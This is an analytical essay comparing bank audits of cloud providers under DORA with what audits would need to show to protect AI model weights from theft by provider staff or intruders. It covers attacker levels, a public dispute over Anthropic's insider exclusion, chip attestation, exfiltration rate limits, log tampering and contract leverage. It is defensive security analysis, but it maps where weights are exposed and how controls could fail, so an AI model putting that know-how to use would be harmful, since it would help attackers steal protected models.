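The joint audits of AWS, Microsoft and Google show that some banks use their audit rights every year, but other contracts go unexamined for long periods. ECB Banking Supervision found that about 12% of contracts for critical functions were non-compliant. Banks had not audited 60% of these non-compliant contracts in the previous three years, and had not properly assessed the risks of 20%. The 60% figure covers only badly managed contracts, so it can't be applied to the rest, and it combines cloud services with other outsourcing.

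There is also more to audit each year. In February 2025, ECB Banking Supervision reported that nearly all the banks it supervises had cloud contracts for critical functions. They spent about €57 million each on cloud outsourcing, 13.5% more than a year earlier.

*An Innovative and Effective Approach on Third Parties Auditing (featuring AI)*, by two Deutsche Bank auditors (Boaretto and Pasini, 2025), describes how a bank sets audit priorities. The bank's Italian business used more than 500 third-party services in 2024, about 400 of them from outside companies. More than 70 outsourcing arrangements supported critical or important functions. A team that did ten audits a year would need at least seven years to examine each of these critical arrangements once, so the auditors sort suppliers into three levels of risk and use the level to decide how often to audit each supplier and how many tests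 to run. They can move a supplier to a higher level after a data breach, for example.

Banks that use their audit rights don't always get what they ask for. Financial firms told the U.S. Treasury that some providers gave only limited cooperation when customers wanted to test their own recovery plans. One firm paid for the option to move to a second region in an emergency, but found it hard to check that the provider could deliver if many customers needed it at once. These interviews are several years old, but European internal auditors made a similar complaint to the ECB in 2024.

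The 62 responses to the UK consultation on critical third parties suggest the same conclusion. Providers wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information, according to Financial News. Most UK banks with important cloud contracts should already have had audit rights by then, because the PRA had expected this since 2021. The firms' requests suggest that these rights had not given them enough information.

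This is only weak evidence that providers were withholding something important. Banks have good reason to ask for more information when providers would bear most of the cost of preparing it, and providers have good reason to call the existing information sufficient. The people who answer a consultation also have the strongest interest in its outcome.

### Has security improved?

The most comprehensive figures come from the EU's first annual report on major technology incidents under DORA. Financial firms reported 3,383 such incidents for 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. About a third affected more than one country, but the direct impact on customers and transactions was generally limited. Almost a third involved third parties (technology providers and other organisations), according to a summary by Spain's securities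 regulator, CNMV, *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026).

Germany's experience was similar. BaFin received more than 600 reports of serious incidents in DORA's first year and knew of no major damage to the system, according to *One year of DORA* (2026), the accounting firm Baker Tilly's account of a BaFin event in December 2025. That is reassuring, but audits of cloud providers may have had little to do with it, because good backups or a competent emergency team can also get a bank through an incident.

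None of this shows whether cloud services are safer than before. Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT related incidents under DORA* describes the EU report as a baseline for measuring future trends, so there is no earlier year for comparison. Figures from different countries are also hard to compare. In Austria, 63% of the 103 serious incidents in 2025 were related to external technology providers, according to Schmeisser. That is about twice the EU's share for third parties of all kinds. Austrian banks may depend more on outside suppliers, or they may classify incidents differently. If the EU total rises in 2026, the reason could be better reporting.

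Even consistent figures over many years would not isolate the effect of audits. When a cloud provider fixes a weakness in its own systems, it usually fixes it for every customer. A bank that has never audited AWS benefits from another bank's audit as much as the bank that carried it out, so comparing the two banks would show no difference. Comparing suppliers would also be misleading, because banks such as Deutsche Bank examine their riskiest suppliers most closely. The audited suppliers could have more incidents than the others even if every audit helped.

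The auditors' findings and the repairs that followed would be more direct evidence, but the participants keep them secret. Deutsche Börse's efforts to get providers to address the findings suggest that audits lead to some changes. How much those changes reduced the risk of an outage or theft is unknown.

### The October 2025 outage

On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's northern Virginia region disrupted websites and apps around the world. Two automated programs that maintained the network address of a database service interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other systems could no longer find the database. AWS restored the address within about three hours, but the resulting failures elsewhere took most of the day to clear. The outage affected many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster. They included Lloyds Banking Group in the UK and Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency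 exchange.

European banks had been auditing AWS together since 2017, but their audits did not prevent the outage. This is unsurprising, because the flaw caused trouble only when the two programs ran in an unlucky order, and AWS's own engineers had missed it. An auditor checks whether a provider reviews and tests its software properly, and can't look for every mistake in the software itself.

An audit had a better chance of revealing why a fault in Virginia could affect a bank in Britain. Some AWS functions that customers use worldwide depended on systems in the Virginia region. Financial firms had told the U.S. Treasury years earlier that they did not fully understand such internal dependencies. Incidents at other providers had also been warnings. In March 2021, an update to Microsoft's login system caused a nearly worldwide outage of its cloud services. In July 2022, the cooling failed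 at a Google data centre, and an early attempt to limit the damage mistakenly diverted traffic away from three zones instead of one.

A bank can use its audit right to ask which distant systems its service depends on. But the joint audits have concentrated on the regions where the members run their own systems, such as Frankfurt, and auditors there can easily overlook a dependency on Virginia. A bank that found the dependency would still have to prepare for its failure, for example by arranging a way to keep payments running without the affected functions. Switching to another provider during the outage would rarely have been possible, since nearly all the firms the U.S. Treasury interviewed said this was not technically feasible for complex services.

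The EU designated its first critical providers four weeks after the outage, and the UK did so the following July, so the outage is not a test of direct oversight by the authorities.

A single outage is only weak evidence about whether audits work. Suppose someone thinks audits are equally likely to have no effect or to halve the yearly chance of a serious outage, from 20% to 10%. After a year with an outage, they should lower their probability that audits work from 50% to 33%, and after a year without one, they should raise it to only 53%. Real audits are harder to judge because nobody knows how likely an outage would have been without them.

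### Four criticisms of cloud audits

Audits are sometimes criticized for going out of date quickly. By the time the auditors finish their report, the provider may have changed its software thousands of times and replaced some of the staff whose access they checked. DORA partly addresses this by giving banks a right to monitor the service continuously. Many financial firms already use the provider's dashboards and logs, or their own tools, to avoid relying on old assessments. But most of these tools cover the customer's own systems, so a bank may have nothing more recent than the last audit or assurance report on the provider's buildings, staff and internal software.

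Providers also influence what auditors examine, and they know far better than the auditors where the weak points are. Banks reply that they write the detailed scope themselves. This works for problems that an experienced auditor would think of, but less well for an internal tool that the auditors have never heard of, because they won't know to ask for it even though they have the right to see it. A provider's former engineers would therefore be valuable members of an audit team.

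Small banks often lack the expertise to use their rights. All the firms that the U.S. Treasury interviewed had to retrain staff or hire people to manage their cloud systems, and small and medium-sized firms had the most trouble finding people. Some rely heavily on consultants or on companies that resell cloud services, and may not notice a consultant's mistake until too late. Even large firms had backlogs in checking the providers' updates. Pooled audits help, as the German insurers showed by sharing one outside auditor. Direct oversight should help too, since any improvement it brings also benefits small banks. But neither can check how a particular bank has set up its own part of the service, which is where most publicly reported cloud incidents begin.

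The last criticism is that the rules are about keeping services running and do little against theft. The rules themselves only partly support this:

| Source of the checks | Interruption | Theft or unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| DORA's contract terms | Service levels, contingency plans, exit strategy | Confidentiality terms, security measures, tests that imitate real attackers |
| EU direct oversight | Recovery plans, ease of moving data | Data confidentiality, physical security of data centres |
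| UK rules for critical third parties | Maximum disruption, yearly tests, rehearsals with customers | Cyber resilience, reports of incidents that may seriously harm confidentiality |
| Deutsche Bank's supplier audits in Italy | Backups, disaster recovery | Privileged accounts, logs, encryption, physical access |

Auditors do use the security provisions. Boaretto and Pasini list separate tests for how a supplier monitors privileged accounts, who grants and withdraws access, and how it encrypts data in storage and in transit. Their audits also consider fraud and collusion. The tests cover many of the things a thief would try to exploit.

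The criticism is more accurate about priorities. Regulators choose which providers to oversee based mainly on the damage an interruption would do, and their requirements on interruptions are more exact than those on access to customer data. UK providers must set and test a time limit for disruption, but no rule sets a comparable limit on how many employees can copy a customer's data.

Supervisors who learn from incidents will also learn mostly about failures. Only 10% of the major incidents reported in the EU for 2025 were related to cybersecurity, according to Katten, and system failures and external events caused most of the rest. CNMV takes the small number of cybersecurity incidents as a sign that existing protections work. That may be right for attacks that disrupt a service or get noticed. But a firm can't report a theft it hasn't discovered, so a low count is much weaker evidence that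 nobody has secretly copied anything.

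## What would an audit have to show about model weights?

A theft of model weights can go unnoticed, so an audit would have to show that nobody on the provider's side could copy them. That includes employees, contractors and any intruder who has taken over one of their accounts, since an intruder with an administrator's account has the same access as the administrator.

### Where the weights are exposed

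A provider stores model weights as files, sends them over a network to the machines that need them, and keeps them in the memory of the accelerators (the specialised chips that run the model) while the model is working. Encryption protects weights well in storage and in transit, because someone who steals an encrypted disk or records encrypted traffic can't use the data without the key.

Encryption "at rest", meaning in storage, doesn't protect weights in use. An accelerator runs a model by multiplying the weights with numbers that represent the user's text. It needs the decrypted weights for this, so some system has to fetch the key and decrypt the file whenever the model starts. A bank's system might decrypt one customer's record for a fraction of a second, but all the weights of a popular model stay decrypted in memory all day because users are always sending it requests. Anyone who controls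 the running machine, or who can get the key released to a machine of their own, doesn't have to break the encryption to get the weights.

There are also many copies of the weights, and a thief needs only one. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists its main commercial models as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Each place that serves a model needs the weights nearby.

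### How strong an attacker?

Whether weights are "secure" depends on who is trying to take them. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the strongest attackers that a developer could plausibly stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies and similar institutions |
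| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those institutions |

A dishonest technician at a cloud provider first becomes a concern at SL3. If a foreign intelligence service has recruited the technician, the developer needs SL4 or SL5. The steps between levels are large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attack to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

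No frontier developer claims to be near the top of this scale. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary from a security point of view, reports that Anthropic aims to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes nation states with novel attacks and "sophisticated insiders", and says that neither it nor any other frontier developer is currently secure against them. Its view of competitors is an informed opinion, since it can't inspect their security. Its admission about itself is better evidence, because a company has little reason to understate its own security. In RAND's terms, Anthropic is below SL4, and it may not fully reach SL3 either because it excludes some insiders.

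That is less than Anthropic thinks the industry will need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. The policy describes this as a recommendation for all developers, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, objects to the exclusion of nation states, pointing out that Anthropic now has an unreleased model, somewhat more capable than those it sells, that would be extremely bad to lose.

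Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at suppliers that label training data exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including one it had not generally released. They had access for about two weeks, until Anthropic found out and shut it off within 90 minutes. The incident did not involve weights, and Anthropic could not have shut off access to a stolen copy of them in the same way.

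### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. His *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) starts from the premise that a developer's weights are no safer than its cloud provider.

The policy was an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, numbered 2.2. It promised that models needing the ASL-3 standard would be "highly protected" against most attackers who wanted their weights. Anthropic had released its first model under that standard, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The promise covered "corporate espionage teams" but excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. An insider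 counted as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they had or could request access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic had added this exclusion that same May by amending a footnote. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Habryka argued roughly that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have an interest in a leading AI company's weights, and that if an executive at one of them ordered a team to take the weights, that team would be a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic had promised to stop. The team's members would not be "insiders", he argued, because they don't work for Anthropic. They would not belong to the ten or so exempt groups either, because people with physical access to the machines don't need a novel hacking technique.

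Anthropic offered Claude in many of the providers' regions, which suggested to Habryka that the weights were in many ordinary data centres without special precautions. He doubted that Anthropic had cameras in them, or entry records that nobody could alter. Even if it did, he argued, it could have done little to check that the records were accurate and the cameras covered the right machines. Protecting a running computer from people with unlimited physical access is extremely difficult, so he concluded that a competent team with an executive's backing could steal the weights.

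He thought this was unlikely. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He had no evidence that anyone had tried. He did not call Anthropic reckless, but he wanted to know whether its written commitments meant anything.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". He said it had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named, but that he could not comment on specific partnerships.

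Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, answered instead that the May 2025 amendment put the threat Habryka described outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was no more capable than it was then.

The two replies are consistent, because a company can apply the same security controls everywhere without claiming that they will stop a skilled attacker. But Habryka could dispute different things in each, and most of the discussion that followed was about the word "insider".

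Karnofsky read "insiders" broadly, as people with authorised access, whoever employs them, and cited a definition published by the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka replied that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the policy that way. He estimated that the broad reading would count 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, whom the promise does not cover, and that his own reading would count 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not accept the larger figure. He did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, so he thought Anthropic's staff would outnumber the outsiders in this group.

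That reply exposed a problem with the policy's wording. The footnote referred to access to *systems that process* weights. A data-centre manager may be able to enter the hall and log in to the machines without permission to access the weights. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with permission, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded that way. Habryka pointed out that if only people with permission were exempt, the manager was not, so Anthropic had promised to stop the manager after all.

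Karnofsky more or less agreed. In a later reply, he said Anthropic was protected against partners' employees who had physical access but no authorisation. His impression was that the protection was good enough, but he said he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

So the argument over a definition had become a factual one about whether a person with access to the building but not to the weights could get the weights out. Another participant thought not, because AWS designs its servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. That is real evidence, but it covers only one of the three providers. Habryka replied that people with physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what stronger protection would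 require, and said that most of those measures were not standard practice in data centres.

Nobody could settle the question in public, because Habryka had no inside information, Clinton could not discuss the partnerships, and Karnofsky was relying on colleagues. Clinton answered Habryka briefly by email, but part of the answer was off the record.

### What Anthropic's policy says now

Karnofsky had said he would push for a clearer policy. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the disputed clause is gone. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, neither lists the attackers Anthropic promises to stop nor defines an insider. Instead, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to describe them in regular risk reports.

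The same ambiguity appears in those reports. In February 2026 Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders, and again defined them as insiders with access to systems that process weights. The definition doesn't settle whether a provider's technician is an insider. A little evidence favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic justified the 2025 exclusion by writing that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft did not much affect the risk. This seems to mean its own employees, although Anthropic did not specify.

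The February report also lists ten security controls, several of which concern Anthropic's own employees. A second employee must approve access to the weights, only approved software can run on employees' devices, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in. Other controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave a sensitive environment, would also hinder someone at a provider. None of the ten deals specifically with who may open a server or replace a part in a rented data centre. The August report also has ten controls, but it redacts caveats on six of them, according to ai.rud.is, and readers can't tell which six.

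Anthropic has arranged some outside scrutiny, but not the kind that would have settled the dispute. About once a year it commissions a review of whether it followed its policy's procedures, but the review doesn't cover how well its protections work. It is also working towards having outsiders review its risk reports with few or no redactions. It wants these reviewers to be experts on dangerous capabilities in AI models, who may know little about data centres, and they would judge Anthropic's account of its security without visiting the machines.

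### How a chip can prove what it is running

Part of the evidence need not come from people at all. Confidential computing is a way of running software in a protected part of a chip that the machine's administrators can't read. It relies on remote attestation, in which the chip sends a signed statement about its own software that a distant party can check. For model weights, it would work as follows:

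1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator. The key never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for a matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. When the accelerator starts, it accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed. It also computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
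3. The developer sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs its fingerprints together with that number, which shows that the answer is new and not a recording of an old one.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of software that the developer has approved.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this accelerator can read it.
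6. The accelerator shuts the host out of its memory, decrypts the weights inside and runs the model. It encrypts sensitive data again before sending it anywhere the host could read it.

The host is the ordinary computer that the accelerator is plugged into, and the provider's administrators usually control it. If the scheme works, an administrator with every privilege on the host sees only encrypted data. A technician who loads altered firmware cannot decrypt the weights, because the firmware's fingerprint no longer matches and the key server does not release the key.

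Attestation lets a developer check every accelerator, and do so more often than a yearly audit. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 accelerators and somebody has altered the software on 20 of them. An auditor who examined 25 at random would have about a 5% chance of picking at least one of the 20. With attestation, the key server checks all 10,000 each time they request the key, and it can repeat the check every hour. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to verify attestations continuously and to keep the results in logs that show any tampering.

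A matching fingerprint shows only that the approved software started. If that software has a flaw, the fingerprint will still match on every accelerator that runs it.

### What current accelerators cannot prove

The most detailed public list of what is missing comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, published by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026, is only version 0.1. Its listed contributors include Clinton and OpenAI's chief information security officer, though being listed doesn't imply that they endorse it.

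The draft requires an accelerator to protect itself even when an attacker controls the host. Current products only partly do this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, so a weakness there also endangers the accelerator. The draft calls for the accelerator to control both functions itself.

Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their confidential computing is meant to withstand. This is the most important gap for the dispute between Habryka and Anthropic, which was about people with physical access to the machines. The draft calls for tamper protection around the parts of a chip where data is unencrypted. It also calls for encrypted links between accelerators, because a large model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange data.

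A third gap concerns the order of operations. An accelerator can check that each operation has been approved, but a hostile host might combine approved operations in an order that reveals something it shouldn't. Current products have no defence against this. Thiergart and colleagues describe two promising defences. Firmware could verify the whole sequence of operations, as researchers have demonstrated in a design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, developers could run only large, pre-assembled blocks of code that someone has checked for leaks. The second option doesn't require the manufacturer's help, but it may complicate the developer's own work.

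New hardware features take years to develop, and a developer can't add them to chips it already rents. It also couldn't simply move its public service to an SL5 facility, because under the draft an SL5 network is cut off from all outside networks. That suits a model that does research inside the company but not one that answers the public. For some years, the most widely used models will probably run on accelerators whose attestations don't cover physical attacks, so somebody will have to inspect the buildings.

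### What is left to inspect

The table sets out what an inspection would need to cover. The last column relies on public information about bank audits: the joint audits of AWS, the domains of the Cloud Controls Matrix and Deutsche Bank's account of its supplier tests. The audit reports are secret, so some auditors may have gone further than the column shows.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Do bank audits examine it? |
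|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the machines, in person or remotely? | A full list of people with entry or administrator rights, checked against door, camera and login records | Yes, usually by sample |
| Who holds the keys to the weights? | Where the keys are stored, who can use or export them, and a record of each use | Partly: they cover keys for stored and transmitted data, but apparently not the release of keys to accelerators |
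| Which software may run? | The approved list, who can change it, and attestation records, including refusals | Partly: they cover how the provider approves changes, but apparently not what each machine is running |
| Which logs would survive a dishonest administrator? | Copies that the people recorded in them can't alter, and how long the provider keeps them | Partly: they cover logging and monitoring in general |
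| Who maintains the hardware? | Repair records, escorts, serial numbers of removed parts, proof of destruction | Partly: they cover physical security and can cover the disposal of disks, but no public account mentions accelerators |
| How fast could the weights leave? | The limits on outgoing data, who can raise them, and a test with a dummy file | Not in any public account |

A developer could copy much of what banks do, particularly their checks on staff access. Bank auditors usually work from samples, which would suit a developer less well. A bank can learn from a sample that its provider is slow to cancel badges, but a developer would want to check everyone who can reach the machines that hold its weights, and there should be few enough people to do that.

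The people best placed to steal weights may also be able to edit the logs of what they did. An auditor can check for this by comparing records kept by different people. If the door system shows four entries to a hall one night and the camera shows five people, one of the two records is wrong. The auditor should choose which night to check, and do so only once it is too late for the provider to prepare. It is better still to send a copy of the log straight to the developer as events happen, since nobody at the provider can change that copy afterwards.

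Attestation helps least with hardware maintenance. The signed statement shows that a chip is genuine, but not where it is, who has physical access to it or what happened to it during repairs. Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in the most sensitive areas, a constant escort for everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, and a record of what those visitors did. An ordinary cloud data centre probably can't apply these rules throughout, but it might be able to in a separate, locked area for one developer's machines. An auditor could compare the serial numbers in the racks with the developer's list of attested chips and look for signs that someone had opened the equipment.

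The last row of the table is based on a physical limit on outgoing data. This defence suits model weights unusually well because the weights are enormous and the text a model produces is tiny, so a limit can let the text through while obstructing theft of the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection allows 100 kilobytes a second. The connection could carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text each second, but sending the weights out would take about 231 days, even if nobody noticed the thief and all other traffic stopped. Under the draft, hardware would enforce the limit, so that it still held after other defences had failed. A busy public service would need a higher limit, which would weaken the protection in proportion. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out of the building, which is one more reason to keep track of removed parts.

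Attestation also moves some of the risk to the developer's own key server and list of approved software. If the key server runs as an ordinary application in the same provider's cloud, the provider's administrators may be able to reach it and the keys it holds. An auditor should check where the key server runs and who can change the list. The auditor should also confirm that the weights cannot reach a machine that skips attestation, such as an older cluster or a backup, because attestation records don't cover machines that were never enrolled.

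How useful these checks are depends on who the thief is. Against a single dishonest technician, an inspection can be very informative, because the provider's management wants to catch the technician as much as the developer does. Habryka's case was a theft ordered by the provider's leadership. The auditor would then be relying on records, escorts and explanations from the organisation under suspicion, and a few days on site might reveal nothing. Attestation is stronger in that case, because the provider can't forge the chip's signature, but it doesn't protect against physical attacks, which a provider's leadership could arrange more easily than anyone. An audit can't rule out such a theft, but it makes the theft riskier, because more people would have to lie and more records would have to match.

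An audit could still have taken the argument between Habryka and Karnofsky much further than they could alone. An auditor with access to the providers could have counted the people able to reach machines that process Claude's weights, replacing Habryka's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000. The auditor could also have counted how many of those people had permission to handle the weights, and used a dummy model to test whether someone without permission could extract it. Anthropic could have published both counts and the test result without naming any buildings or describing any controls.

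## Could AI developers win the same rights by contract?

An AI developer can ask its cloud provider for the audit clause that banks have, but the provider may refuse. The biggest developers spend enough for a provider to take the request seriously. However, their bargaining position is weakened because they badly need the processors and can sign without the clause, whereas a bank would break the law by doing so.

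### What developers have now

Hyperscalers' standard terms mostly offer customers reports instead of access. Under AWS's standard data processing addendum, for example, a customer with a right to audit AWS under data protection law exercises that right by instructing AWS to carry out its usual external audits, and receives the auditor's report. The customer can ask for a different kind of audit, and may end the agreement if AWS declines.

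Cloud providers offer banks additional contract terms. AWS has an addendum for customers covered by DORA, Microsoft has a financial services amendment, and Google publishes a comparison of its financial contract with DORA's requirements. Google's terms give financial firms, their supervisors and anyone they appoint rights to information, access and audit, including audits at the premises Google uses for the service. The wording an AI developer would need therefore already exists, as do the teams that receive auditors, but the providers wrote these terms for regulated financial firms, not AI developers.

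European data protection law gives developers a partial substitute. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for another to allow audits, including inspections. A developer with European users could use this right to audit the machines that handle their conversations, which also hold the decrypted weights. The audit would have to concern the personal data, so it could cover who can read a running machine's memory but not how the provider protects a training cluster with no user data on it.

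Negotiated contracts can go further. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI processors, has filed two contracts with the US securities regulator, with some terms blacked out. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI bars CoreWeave from accessing anything OpenAI stores on its machines, which would include model weights, except to comply with the law. The agreement also lets OpenAI scan CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses and try to break into them. OpenAI must take reasonable precautions, share the results with CoreWeave and otherwise keep them confidential.

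That right is substantial because a successful break-in is better evidence than a certificate. But OpenAI generally may not decompile CoreWeave's software to see how it works, and an attack over the network wouldn't reveal who carries old parts out of the building.

CoreWeave must also protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own, and keep up with industry standards such as SOC 2. If OpenAI wants stricter security, it can request it as a new feature under the contract. CoreWeave must provide the feature unless that would be technically or commercially impracticable, and OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. A developer could try to buy a locked area or a two-person access rule this way, though it would first have to agree on a price with the provider.

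The terms are different in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, under which CoreWeave "may choose" whether to supply a requested feature. However, Meta may cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave does not reasonably cooperate with questions about its security practices. With rented processors, this could mean taking the models off machines that Meta is still paying for, so Meta would have to be very worried to do it.

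Both contracts leave the detailed security standards to a separate exhibit, so these clauses don't show whether OpenAI or Meta may send in auditors. They do show that developers negotiate over security, with varying results. OpenAI was in a strong position with CoreWeave because it had signed three agreements worth up to about $22.4 billion in total, according to Signal Integrity Journal.

Less is public about contracts with the hyperscalers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, came with 33 exhibits. They include financing agreements with AWS and Google, a lease for chips and two office leases, but no contract for cloud hosting, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). OpenAI has no public filing of its own, and most of its computing contracts have no published cancellation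 terms, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

The hyperscalers may still have granted audit rights to either company. A prospectus concentrates on what could cost investors money, and a right to visit a data centre is unlikely to matter much to them. Holden Karnofsky's remark in 2025 that Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls suggests that the partners showed it something. But a provider can show a customer documents voluntarily without giving it a right to demand them again. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has such a right until somebody publishes a hosting contract.

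### Contracts that are hard to leave

The spending terms are much better known. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimum amounts that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) adds the terms of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary that rents out processors and builds its own models. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) divides the yearly value of each commitment by the supplier's revenue to show how much each supplier depends on Anthropic.

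| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Ends | Yearly value as share of supplier's revenue | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | 4.1% | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | 1.5% | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | 2.1% | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix; also for capacity it has not delivered |
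| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 63% | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

An audit's value would depend on whether the customer could leave the provider over what it found. DORA requires that a bank be able to leave a provider that has evident weaknesses in how it protects data. But Anthropic can leave a hyperscaler only over a serious breach of contract, and only after the hyperscaler has had a chance to fix it.

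Suppose Anthropic's auditors found that 500 of a provider's employees could log in to the machines that run Claude. If the provider had promised to keep the number below 50, it would probably be in breach and would have to cut the number or risk losing the contract. If the provider had promised only to follow industry standards, Anthropic might have no remedy. It could move Claude elsewhere but would still owe the contract's minimum payments. A developer therefore needs precise security promises as much as the right to check them.

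### Why a legal duty gives banks leverage

DORA makes the audit clause a legal duty of the customer. This duty works by changing what the provider expects to happen after refusing.

Suppose a provider makes €1 million a year in profit from each of 200 banks, and granting audit rights would cost it €200,000 a year per bank, or €40 million in total. If banks may sign without the clause, and the provider expects only 5% of them to leave over it, refusing costs €10 million a year in lost profit, so the provider refuses. If no bank may sign without the clause, refusing costs all €200 million, so the provider agrees. The requirement changes the provider's decision without the banks having to grow or negotiate better.

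The duty also protects a bank that insists on an adequate audit clause. Without the duty, a competitor could sign the contract that the bank rejected and launch its new app first. But the duty works only if the provider believes that banks will obey it. Some banks have signed non-compliant contracts, but their supervisors can make them fix the contracts, whereas an AI developer has no such supervisor.

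### A developer facing the same refusal

A large developer's advantage over any bank is the size of its order. The largest banks in the euro area each spend about €57 million a year on all their cloud outsourcing. Anthropic's minimum spend with Amazon alone averages about $11 billion a year, according to Sean.

Suppose Amazon makes a 20% profit on the contract, or $2.2 billion a year, and a thorough audit would cost it $10 million a year. It should then agree to the audit if refusing carried even a 0.5% risk of losing the contract. The expense is therefore unlikely to stop a hyperscaler from agreeing. It would more likely refuse because it was worried about other customers' security, setting a precedent, or what a competitor's auditors might see.

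The calculation changes when processors are scarce, because Amazon could rent the same machines to another customer. If that customer brought in 95% as much profit, losing Anthropic would cost Amazon only $110 million a year, and granting the audit would be worthwhile only if the risk of losing Anthropic exceeded 9%.

Computing capacity is currently scarce. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic scrambled for capacity after unexpected demand for its products. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost it "significantly more" than long-term capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) identifies this as one of the main reasons for the company's $567 million operating loss. A developer that walked out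 of a negotiation over an audit clause could expect to pay such prices, and might not find enough processors.

| | Bank in the EU | Large AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| If the provider refuses an audit right | May not use it for critical functions | May sign anyway |
| Other customers in the same position | Must demand the same clause | Negotiate separately |
| Size of the order | Small for a hyperscaler | Among the largest it has |
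| Alternatives | Another cloud, or the bank's own computers | Few suppliers with enough processors |
| Provider's other roles | Usually none | Investor, reseller and competitor |
| Who can help enforce the right | The bank's supervisor | Courts or arbitrators |

Developers have tried to become less dependent on any one supplier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building software that distributes its work over Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips at different providers. OpenAI calls its suppliers a "resilient portfolio". Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Spreading work across providers makes a developer's threat to leave one more credible, but it also puts the model weights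 in more buildings, each with its own staff who could pose a security risk.

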